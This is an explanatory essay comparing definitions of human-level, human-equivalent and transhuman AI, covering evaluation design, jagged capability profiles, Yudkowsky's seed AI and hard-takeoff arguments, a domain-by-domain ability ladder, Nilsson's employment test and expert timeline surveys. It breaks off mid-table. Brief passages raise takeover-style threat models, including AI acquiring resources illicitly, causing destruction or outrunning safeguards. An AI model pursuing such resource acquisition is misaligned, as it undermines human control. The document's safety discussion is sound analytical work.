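# Human-equivalent AI and transhuman AI: how the terms are defined and why the difference matters for project goals

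## What it means to compare a machine with a human

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs as well as humans on a stated range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, and most writers also require it to be at least human-level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual field. Older texts use "human-equivalent AI" for AI whose overall intelligence matches a human's, and "transhuman AI" for AI whose overall intelligence exceeds the human level. "Transhuman" can also describe a person whom technology has enhanced beyond ordinary human limits. This sense is largely unrelated to the first, since a transhuman AI need not contain anything human and the technology that enhances a person need not be AI.

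Researchers, companies and governments have set goals of all these kinds, often using the same words to mean different things. A laboratory may call its system human-level because it outscores the typical adult on a set of exams, while a critic rejects the label because the same system cannot plan a week's work, and both may have their facts right. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, argue that this ambiguity contributes to subjective claims and makes progress hard to track.

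### Four choices in a definition

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, describes human-level AI as any AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. This definition limits the tasks to cognitive problems, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Its comparator, the person or group against whom the machine is measured, is "an average human". The word "most" is its aggregation rule, which turns many separate results into a single verdict. The definition doesn't specify the conditions, as a complete one would: how long the machine may take, what it may cost to run and which tools it may use. Changing the tasks, comparator, aggregation rule or conditions can change whether the same machine counts as human-level.

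People who choose the tasks usually start from either mental abilities or practical skills. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities are short, with about ten to twenty headings, but researchers have not yet established how well an AI system's score on a memory or reasoning test predicts its usefulness at work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but much longer. The US government's occupational database has 232 work activities and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills, so an evaluator must choose a subset and justify the choice. These lists also become outdated, since AI may change which skills employers want.

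Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Other evaluators use experts, or whoever is easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to using whoever is easy to recruit and offer a scale anchored to the whole world's population. If a share p of humanity would answer a question correctly, the question has difficulty L = −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that a person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A machine's level in an ability such as reasoning then corresponds to a definite fraction of humanity. The scale's weak point is the estimate of p, because nobody has tested the whole world. Romero and colleagues had a language model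 extrapolate p from school tests and other public datasets, and they could check its estimates only against subgroups within the samples they had.

It also matters whether a machine is compared with one human or a composite of many. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and one of the results they describe is a machine that scores above the median of the human sample in all ten. Few people in the sample would do so. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Building a machine with no ability below the typical level is therefore considerably harder than building one as good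 as a typical person.

The conditions of the comparison, such as speed and cost, are the easiest part of a definition to leave out. Speed matters because a late answer can be useless, as when a self-driving car spots a hazard too late to avoid it. According to AISafety.info, the researcher Richard Ngo classifies AI by how long tasks take a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, and a "1-month AGI" can do most tasks that take a month. Cost matters too, and the research group AI Impacts distinguishes human-level performance at any cost from human-level performance at a cost similar to a human's.

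Tools are the hardest condition to settle. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the human participants the same ones. They admit this is difficult, because a system that searches the web during a history quiz is no longer showing what it remembers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build software agents for business tasks, illustrates the problem. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and the AI scored below the better of the two on most tasks. But the people could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the same Claude Opus 4.8 model as the AI they competed with. The benchmark therefore compares a model with a person helped by that model, which is realistic for a modern office but provides little evidence about an unaided human.

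### Level, generality and likeness

How well a machine performs and how many things it can do are separate properties. A chess program plays better than any human but does nothing else, while a ten-year-old does thousands of things, most of them unremarkably. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, describes a scheme with one axis for performance and another for breadth. It also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the scheme for allowing only two breadths, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. With degrees, one can describe a system that covers most office work but no physical work without deciding whether it is "general".

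Human-level also differs from human-like. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) uses "human-level" for matching or exceeding human accuracy and "human-like" for showing human patterns of error, doubt and disagreement. A program that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods no person would use is human-level but not human-like. A program that hesitates and errs where people do, but more often, may be human-like but below human level. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) defines likeness by internal process rather than behaviour, but also treats the two properties as logically independent.

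Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to score AI systems. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A machine with a perfect score on that benchmark would beat the human average but resemble hardly anyone. The researchers chose subjective subjects such as humour and morals, so the result does not apply to arithmetic, where copying human mistakes would be pointless.

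### The jagged profile

AI systems tend to be far above the human level in some areas and below it in others, which researchers call a jagged profile. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment that described a "jagged technological frontier." In the experiment, AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that appeared similar.

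Suppose evaluators test a machine on ten abilities against a sample of adults. It outscores 99% of the sample on six abilities, 40% on three and 5% on one. The bar is the 50th percentile, which represents the typical adult.

| Aggregation rule | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the ten | 99 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 71.9 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 56.0 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 29.8 | No |
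| Weakest ability | 5 | No |

The geometric and harmonic means penalise low scores, the harmonic more severely. The machine reaches the human-level threshold in six abilities out of ten, so it is human-level on "most tasks" but not on "every task", and further testing will not settle which description is right. Even the plain average depends on the units. The machine's percentiles average 72. Converting them first to standard deviations from the human average, again assuming a normal distribution, gives an average of about 1.16 above it, which corresponds to roughly the 88th percentile.

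Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calculated different averages of the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given OpenAI's GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. GPT-5 had scored zero in long-term memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati got 16% by replacing that zero with one millionth; using one thousandth would have roughly doubled the result. His preferred score, 24%, averages the results from a range of averaging rules, so it depends on the range chosen.

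Morris and colleagues measure how uneven a system's performance is by expressing each result in standard deviations from a human average and calculating how widely the results spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, so it no longer fell below average on the puzzles. Two tests are very few, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The human groups also differ, since they describe the mathematics group as expert but not the puzzle group.

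Broader testing suggests that different systems are uneven in similar ways. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight groups of abilities for several current systems. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest in nearly all of them, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that something out of sight still exists) were among the weakest. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) propose that progress is concentrated where training data and ways of scoring performance are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. If they are right, it would be surprising for a machine to reach human level in all abilities at about the same time, because human abilities did not develop according to how easy it is to collect data on them and grade them.

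### Whether "human-level" defines anything

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and the comparison has no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. Majumdar adds that choosing a representative human would not help, because humans are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large sums that a machine does easily, and they do well at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for.

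Majumdar's replacement is a claim that states all its parameters, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T a family of tasks, μ the frequency with which each task comes up, Π the measure of performance and B the budget of computing, memory, time and tools. The proof that generality depends on μ uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system meets the standard in a world that contains only the first task but fails in a world that contains only the second.

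That proof is correct, but the example is extreme, and Majumdar also claims more than he proves. He says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a machine meets the standard, but his theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the standard allows. Suppose a standard of breadth allows failure on 10% of tasks and a machine fails on 2%. The machine still passes if the mix shifts by up to eight percentage points towards the tasks it fails.

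Many good units began as comparisons, so being a comparison does not disqualify "human-level" as a measure. Romero and colleagues mention horsepower. Horses vary, as people do, but a fixed figure for the power of a horse let engineers compare a mill with a light bulb. Similarly, once Burnell and colleagues have specified their sample, their ten faculties and the median as the threshold, a given machine either meets that threshold or does not. Majumdar's notation can express this claim by using the human score as the threshold. His point about formal generality also matters less than it seems to, because a project to build a machine that does human work does not require competence at every conceivable task. The objection does hold for the phrase "human-level" on its own, which has no settled meaning without tasks, comparator, rule and conditions. A forecast of the year in which machines will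 become "human-level" has the same defect.

### What a project uses a target for

A project's team may want a target to help them choose work, measure progress, decide when to stop or prepare safeguards. A definition that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu complain that a definition based only on performance gives no guidance about what to build. This is only half right, because the team behind the ten-ability machine can see from its profile that one ability is at the 5th percentile, even though the score doesn't show how to raise it. Whether they have reason to raise it depends on the aggregation rule. If the target is the weakest score, only that ability is worth working on, whereas if the target is the median, they have already met it.

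The choice of rule also affects how much progress a team appears to make. Suppose the team lifts the weakest ability from the 5th percentile to the 40th. The lowest score rises from 5 to 40, the mean rises from 71.9 to 75.4 and the median stays at 99. Fourati points out that the weakest-score rule has its own drawback, since even large gains in other abilities leave the score unchanged. The human baseline must also stay fixed. If the human participants may use AI assistants, as in AppSci-Bench, the baseline will probably rise with each new assistant, and a machine can improve for years without getting closer to it.

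The decision to stop is a yes or a no, so the project must now choose between "most" and "every" and decide how much evidence is enough. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

Safeguards depend more on a machine's strongest abilities than on its weakest ones. AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is human-level at all of them, so a developer who waits for the last weak ability to catch up may prepare too late. Morris and colleagues note that the leading developers' safety frameworks already include monitoring for unusually strong dangerous abilities, such as hacking. They would also track the weakest abilities, on the hypothesis that a complex attack requires several abilities working together, though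 they don't yet have data to show this. For dangerous abilities, experts are often the more useful comparison, since a machine that hacks better than the average adult may still pose no threat. The comparison also depends on how the experts were tested, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state how many people formed the human baseline, how uncertain their scores are and how their test differed from the machine's.

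## Yudkowsky's seed AI papers: human-equivalent and transhuman AI as stages of one project

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes AI research as an attempt to find out how intelligence works and to build a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Despite the "or", he treated the two kinds of mind as stages rather than alternatives. The institute's stated goal was a self-improving AI capable of reaching transhumanity, and he thought such an AI would be roughly equal to humans only briefly, if at all.

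Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Most of the paper is a theory of how the parts of a mind fit together, and the last part is about what might happen after someone builds a general intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin later included it as a chapter in a volume they edited, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Yudkowsky has since written that he no longer considers the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, and that everything he produced up to 2002 is "completely obsolete". But his argument about human equivalence rests mainly on the premise that machines and brains differ in design and hardware, so it could be right even if the theory is wrong.

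### Degrees of ability in the 2001 glossary

The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* defines human-equivalence one domain at a time. An AI reaches it in a domain when it can understand human concepts and do work as good as a human's there. A human-equivalent AI has passed the threshold of general competence "in some sense", but the glossary gives no rule for combining the domains, and Yudkowsky concedes that the definition is "ambiguous and arguable". He adds that transhumanity is more blatant. This is true in extreme cases, because a machine that beats people at everything is transhuman however the domains are combined. But a machine slightly better than people overall is as hard to classify as one slightly worse.

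Two terms cover AI below the human level. "Prehuman" usually means an infantlike system or a mere tool, and "infrahuman" a fairly mature AI capable of general thought but well short of human intelligence. A "near-human" AI is slightly above or below the human level, or has some abilities above it and some below, and can deal with people as an equal in bargaining or conflict. This definition allows for uneven abilities, which "human-equivalent" does not obviously do.

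The glossary defines a transhuman AI as one that has substantially exceeded human intelligence. The AI is weakly transhuman if the gap is like the one between Einstein and an average person, and strongly transhuman if it is like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. Superintelligence is enormously beyond human ability. Weak superintelligence is human thought at much higher speed, while strong superintelligence exceeds human intelligence as a human's exceeds that of a chimpanzee, a dog, or possibly a rock. The chimpanzee comparison therefore applies to both strong transhumanity and the lower end of strong superintelligence, and the glossary doesn't distinguish between them.

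Yudkowsky also passes on a suggestion to define a transhuman mind as one with three or four times human computing or cognitive capacity, and a superintelligence as one with a hundred or a thousand times human capacity. If capacity means computing power, these definitions are more exact but measure the wrong thing, since a badly designed program could waste all of that power.

### Seed AI and two kinds of self-improvement

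Yudkowsky proposed that programmers build a primitive but complete mind and have it help improve its own parts as soon as it had any intelligence to contribute, instead of doing all the design work themselves as usual. He called this approach seed AI, and defined a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system then improves itself further.

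The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" and defines it as a general AI that rewrites its own code without human intervention. This definition fits only a late stage of the 2002 plan, since programmers do nearly all the useful work at first.

The 2002 paper contrasts weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, something outside a body of content improves it, and each improvement makes the next easier, but the intelligence of the improver stays roughly constant. In human culture, for example, knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, so culture has grown exponentially, but human brains have stayed essentially the same. Evolution acting on the genes of human ancestors is another example. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also raise the intelligence of whatever is making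 them. Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that does this fully. The statistician I. J. Good had earlier called the idea an "intelligence explosion".

A savings account illustrates the difference. At a fixed rate of interest, the balance grows exponentially, as in the weak process. In the strong process, the rate rises with the balance. If the rate starts near zero, the account grows more slowly than an ordinary one for a long time, but may later grow much faster. Because seed AI could likewise grow slower than exponentially at first and faster later, Yudkowsky refuses to infer its speed from the history of culture. He also warns that self-improvement is not an easy way to create intelligence in the first place, because a system needs some intelligence to improve itself.

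Yudkowsky compares the later stages to a row of dominoes, where the total effect depends on how many further pieces each one knocks over. Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. The total gain is then 1 + r + r² + … times the first improvement, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is twice the first improvement when r is 0.5, and ten times when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the chain stops it. Yudkowsky admits that nobody knows at what point self-improvement becomes open-ended, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

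### Four scales of progress

Yudkowsky tracks an AI's development on four scales because it could advance in one respect and not in another. Three of them have four stages each, which he calls epochs. These three scales start from an optimizing compiler, an ordinary program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.

| Epoch | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
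|---|---|---|---|
| First | The AI can change code but not the algorithm behind it | It applies a few fixed routines until they find nothing more | It adds nothing noticeable beyond an ordinary compiler |
| Second | It can change algorithms, using simple beliefs about what the code is for | More computing power sometimes yields more improvements, but at exponential cost and only of limited kinds | It improves a handful of components without significantly speeding up the project |
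| Third | It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, so it could invent and test new ones | It usually has many possible improvements in view, perhaps minor, but only programmers can open up new kinds | It may do a significant part of the work, but progress comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity |
| Fourth | It can connect an abstract understanding of intelligence to its own code, and could add a new process that contributes to its intelligence | Its own changes sometimes make it smart enough to find new kinds of improvement | It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

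An AI in the third epoch of understanding can invent algorithms, but they may all be worse than the ones its programmers wrote. Whether its inventions help depends on how its skill and effort compare with the programmers'.

The fourth scale, overall intelligence, has three stages:

- **Tool-level AI.** The programmers specify the system's behaviour directly, or the system learns in a single domain by learning algorithms they chose in advance. Yudkowsky thought this kind of AI "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more complex.
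- **Prehuman AI.** The system's intelligence is "not a significant subset of human intelligence", but it is a mind of sorts, with some recognizable parts and at least some mind-like behaviour. A toaster oven is not a prehuman chef, though a general kitchen robot might be.
- **Infrahuman AI.** The system's intelligence is of the same basic character as a human's overall but substantially inferior. It may excel in a few domains where it has senses or other advantages that people lack.

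Yudkowsky suggests testing for the infrahuman stage by whether people who talk to the AI recognize a mind on the other end. An AI does not qualify if it cannot communicate with other minds or model them even primitively, and cannot learn to. The test depends heavily on the judges, since a system could talk convincingly and still be unable to reason about much else.

The scale stops there, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that it does not define human-equivalence or transhumanity. The paper that makes the fullest case for going past the human level therefore gives no criterion for having reached it. Yudkowsky also leaves out the obvious next epochs of the other scales, in which the AI contributes as much as its programmers, then more, and finally continues without them. He explains that AI researchers treated the subject as taboo because earlier claims of human equivalence had fallen short.

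Yudkowsky claims that an AI could become good at improving itself before reaching human-equivalence. He argues that people are naturally poor programmers because nothing in their evolution resembled programming, and he compares a human programmer to a blind painter who must place every dot separately. An AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, might program better than people while still having less general intelligence.

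He also argues in the other direction that if humans can program an AI up to human-equivalence, it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that the resulting AI could never learn to do the same programming. This argument works only if "human-equivalent" means equivalent to the developers. They would be a team of specialists, and an AI equivalent to a typical adult could no more replace them than a typical adult could.

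### Ten advantages and an inference

Yudkowsky lists several large advantages that humans had over the computers of 2002, including far more raw computing power and hardware with built-in support for recognizing patterns. He then lists ten potential advantages of "minds-in-general", meaning minds that need not share the human brain's limits. Google DeepMind drew up a comparable list of digital advantages in 2026.

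Four of the ten advantages concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips execute billions of steps a second, so an AI might do simple, routine thinking far faster than a person. Computers are also good at exact calculation and at recording their own operations. An AI can acquire more hardware, which a brain cannot. Human ancestors' prefrontal capacity took five million years to grow about sixfold relative to other primates, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows that much in 3.9 years. AIs could also share thoughts and skills directly, so several might work as one larger mind. Yudkowsky suggests that a larger mind helps more than additional minds do, since one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, while six people have only a fair advantage over one person.

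Another four advantages come from an AI's access to its own workings. It could have new senses, such as a sense for code. It could mix deliberate and automatic thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write a search program and use its results as part of his intuition. It could inspect and adjust processes that people cannot observe in themselves, such as how a memory forms. It could also improve itself recursively. The last two advantages are freedom from traits that evolution favoured but no longer help people, and access to designs that evolution missed because it can't make several changes at once unless each step towards them is useful.

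Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect an AI with "an anthropomorphic balance of domain competencies". A mind with such varied strengths and weaknesses would be well above people at some things by the time it matched them at others. He also sees no reason to expect an AI to stay in the human range of general intelligence for long. That would require every route to further progress to be blocked at exactly the human level, which he thinks too much of a coincidence. Humans are at that level because they are the first species clever enough to ask the question, not because evolution reached a limit there. He concludes that infrahuman and transhuman AI could both last but human-equivalent AI could not, and calls human equivalence "a chimera", both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

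### How well the inference holds

Later evidence supports the first conclusion. Current systems have the jagged profiles it would lead one to expect, even though researchers built these systems by methods very different from those in the 2002 paper.

The second conclusion is weaker. Chess provides one way to test it, because players share a rating scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2882 for the highest on record. Under the standard rating formula, a beginner facing the best player would expect to score about one point in 160,000 games. Computers took about 49 years to cross this range, then about 11 more to reach the best performance of 2020. In Go, they took more than 30 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*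 (2020). AI Impacts (2020) also estimates that going from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft took about twenty years. Image classification was much quicker, taking three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that human intelligence is a narrow point that AI would pass quickly. Yudkowsky tells AI researchers to ignore the "surface variation" between people and study what separates a human from an amoeba. That is sensible advice for designing a mind, but in several domains AI took decades to cross the range of human ability.

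The games do not refute Yudkowsky, however. People improved the chess and Go programs, so in his terms the process was only weakly self-improving. He applied his argument to AI in general and said it held "doubly" for seed AI, and the games are evidence only against the general version. Chess and Go are also narrow domains, and a general intelligence might cross the range at a different speed. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson later debated strong recursion and fast takeoff across many chapters of a book.

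The claim that human-equivalent AI could not be durable also has a logical gap. It requires a reason to expect a short stay in the human range, and the lack of a reason to expect a long one is not enough. The coincidence argument provides that reason only if the human level is arbitrary for the machine. That level is not entirely arbitrary for a system that learns from human writing, because people produced its examples, and these may be hardest to surpass where the system has no other source of correction. Progress might therefore slow near the human level without any coincidence.

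A machine may also remain far ahead of humans in some abilities and behind in others for many years, while its average stays near the human one. It would count as near-human under the 2001 glossary. The argument against a human balance of abilities doesn't show that this period must be short.

### If human equivalence is the only goal

A project could also stop at the human level on purpose. Its team would then need to recognize that level, and "general competence in some sense" is too vague a criterion for that. If they stopped when the AI's average ability reached the human level, it could already be strongly transhuman in several domains. Stopping as soon as any one ability exceeded people's would be too strict, since even a pocket calculator exceeds people at arithmetic.

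Naming a lower goal can also reduce the safety work a project thinks it needs. *Creating Friendly AI* is mainly about the work of making AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky bases the amount of work required on a project's goal as well as on what it has built. A research project aiming at transhuman AI should include as much safety as its system can usefully represent, two or more steps before it becomes necessary. A company that seriously believes it may eventually reach transhumanity should keep the structure of its safeguards one step ahead of need, and include the 10% of their content that provides 90% of the benefit. For other companies, the requirement depends on the AI's present and expected intelligence, its ability to improve itself and the computing power behind it. A company that regarded human equivalence as the end could therefore be required to do less safety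 work than a company with an identical system that expected to go further.

Yudkowsky wants AI designers to prepare for faster progress than they think likely, and he explains why by comparing the problem to planning a toll bridge. A cautious planner assumes that half the expected drivers will come when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, when engineering the bridge. Similarly, a cautious forecaster allows months or years for an AI to reach transhumanity, while a cautious safety designer plans for it to reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky calls such a fast rise a hard takeoff.

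He also says a hard takeoff could happen before the AI reaches human equivalence. When it becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much safety work the team has finished. A milestone defined by general ability could therefore come too late. One of his proposals is a "controlled ascent" feature, which saves the AI's state and halts it if improvement suddenly accelerates. This doesn't require a definition of the human level, although someone must still decide what counts as sudden.

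A team that builds safeguards several steps early may build them for a kind of machine that nobody goes on to make. Yudkowsky, for example, now counts his 2001 safety designs among his obsolete work. This is a reason to be careful about detailed designs, but it doesn't make it safer to plan only as far as human-equivalent AI.

### A ladder of relative ability

A later page on the LessWrong wiki replaces overall stages with levels of ability in one domain at a time. It compares the AI with the people who program or operate it, because some safety problems depend on whether the AI can outdo them. Most of its examples come from games.

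| Rung | Meaning within a domain | Example | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master | None of its tactics should surprise them |
| Infrahuman | It is weaker but finds some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master | A tactic may surprise them, but not the overall level |
| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | People may lose any contest, and barriers that take human-level ability to break may fail |
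| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 | It will probably find any strategy that a person would |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess in 2006 | People cannot foresee everything it may do, and it may manage things no person can |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | Chess around 2016 | It will find every opportunity that a person would |
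| Strongly superhuman | It is far above people, or wins in ways that shock experts | Speed at arithmetic; first signs in Go in 2017 | It may act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse position |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 | No particular level of danger, but only a known limit can rule out strongly superhuman performance |

The concern at the superhuman level comes from the writer Vernor Vinge's argument that people cannot fully predict a mind smarter than their own. The efficient level matters because some steps, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any goal, and an efficient AI would not overlook them. Efficiency is also unusually easy to test, because evaluators can pair the AI with a human adviser and see whether the results improve. In chess, teams of people and computers still beat computers playing alone for years after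 computers had overtaken people. The teams began to lose that advantage around 2016.

The first two chess examples compare the computer with a master and the third with a strong amateur, so part of the apparent rise between 1986 and 1991 comes from a weaker opponent. An AI also does not have to reach the levels in order. An optimal tic-tac-toe program is not superhuman, because people can learn to play perfectly. In a rich domain, an AI could shock human masters with its play and still make occasional moves they can see are wrong, which would make it strongly superhuman but not efficient.

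A LessWrong page discourages the term "human-equivalent" for the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2002. The word suggests an AI about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which is unlikely. The page is nearly as critical of "human-level". Some writers use that term for general intelligence, which confuses level with breadth, since a general intelligence could exist below the human level. Problems that come with generality, such as an AI's awareness of its wider situation, might therefore appear before its overall performance reaches the human level. The term also derails discussions when someone objects that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities.

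Because the ladder rates each domain separately, it would distinguish an AI that is par-human at breaking into computers and infrahuman at everything else, which a single overall rating would hide. It is less useful for describing a whole job. *Superhuman isn't well specified* accepts chess as a clear case but points out that a remote worker needs many soft skills that are hard to measure. Even if each skill were rated separately, an employer would still have to decide how to combine the ratings.

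## Nilsson's employment test and the expert surveys that followed it

Employers judge whether someone does a job well enough without using a formula to combine ratings of many skills. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed judging machines the same way in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He argued that real human-level AI could do most of the work people do for pay, so researchers could measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In lecture slides, Nilsson lists this "employment" test beside the better-known Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His sample of jobs includes meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

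Nilsson did not want researchers to pass the test by building a separate program for each job. He recommended building a general system with some built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and then teaching it one job after another. A group of AGI researchers adopted his goal in a 2012 roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop. OpenAI's definition of AGI also refers to "economically valuable work".

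### Scoring the test

Evaluators would need a list of jobs, a judgment of whether the machine can do each one, and a way of counting. If a machine can do four of ten listed occupations acceptably, it scores 40%. But if those four employ 70% of the workers, counting workers gives 70%, and "the fraction of jobs" could mean either. Each judgment is also all or nothing, so a machine that could do nine-tenths of the work in every occupation, but not the whole of any, would score zero even though it would change nearly every workplace.

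"Acceptably" sets the standard at whatever an employer or customer will accept, which may be well below the performance of a typical worker. In *Human-Level AI* (2014), AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. This AI would probably pass Nilsson's test, since customers accept the haircuts. Under a stricter standard, AI could replace every worker without counting as human-level. A standard can also be too strict if it requires AI to replace an occupation entirely. AI would fail to do so if a few customers insisted on human waiters, but AI Impacts points out that this would make little difference.

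The score doesn't distinguish one system that has learned forty jobs from forty systems that do one job each. Nilsson cared about that difference, but he included it only in his advice on what to build, not in his test. Evaluators could measure it by recording how much teaching a system needs for each new job.

They would also need evidence from actual workplaces. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked whether several kinds of AGI definition support the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Economic definitions, which include Nilsson's test, could not settle it without evidence of machines taking over human work. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions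 himself, and he says the method still needs independent testing.

Nilsson's test counts only paid work, so it excludes caring for one's own children. This omission matters less because nurseries pay people to do much the same thing. A bigger problem is that the set of paid jobs changes. Suppose machines can do 40 of 100 jobs. Employers automate those 40, people stop doing them for pay, and 20 new jobs appear that only people can do. On an updated list of 80 human jobs, the machines' score falls from 40% to zero, although they have lost no ability. Keeping the original list avoids this, but that list gradually goes out of date as the economy changes.

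Nilsson's sample includes cleaning and roofing, so software without a body would fail part of his test however intelligent it was. A project that builds only software may prefer to leave such jobs out, which would raise the software's score. If 30 of the 100 jobs need a body and the software can do 35 of the other 70, it scores 35% on the full list and 50% on the shorter one.

### Human-level at any cost or at human cost

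A machine might do a job well and still be too expensive to employ. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such an AI is human-level "at any cost", meaning it can do what a human does regardless of price and speed. An AI is human-level "at human cost" if it is as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations.

According to AI Impacts, human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will react to it and for whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly or cause destruction. It links human-level AI at human cost to employment, very rapid economic growth, and whether ordinary AI development could accelerate into an intelligence explosion. A laboratory's security team should therefore prepare before human-level AI becomes affordable, though a labour ministry can wait until then.

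The ministry's wait depends on how fast the price falls. If the first human-level system cost a thousand times as much as a worker and its price halved every year, it would match the worker's cost in about ten years. If the price fell tenfold each year, the wait would be three years. AI Impacts observed that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. But some cost more, and an early system might be much slower than a person, so AI Impacts concluded that nobody could say much about the delay in general.

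### Four definitions and their dates

Several groups have asked experts when machines will be able to do human work. They describe the milestone in terms of jobs or tasks, as Nilsson did, but they use different thresholds.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, drawn from two conferences, a Greek AI society and a list of the most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts ran its own surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says almost all the questions were identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the last two. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues, although most questions went to only some of them. The most recent definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts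 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Milestone | Definition | Who answered, and when | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Müller and Bostrom | A machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 170 people, 2012–13 | 2040 |
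| HLMI, AI Impacts | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 1,714 researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
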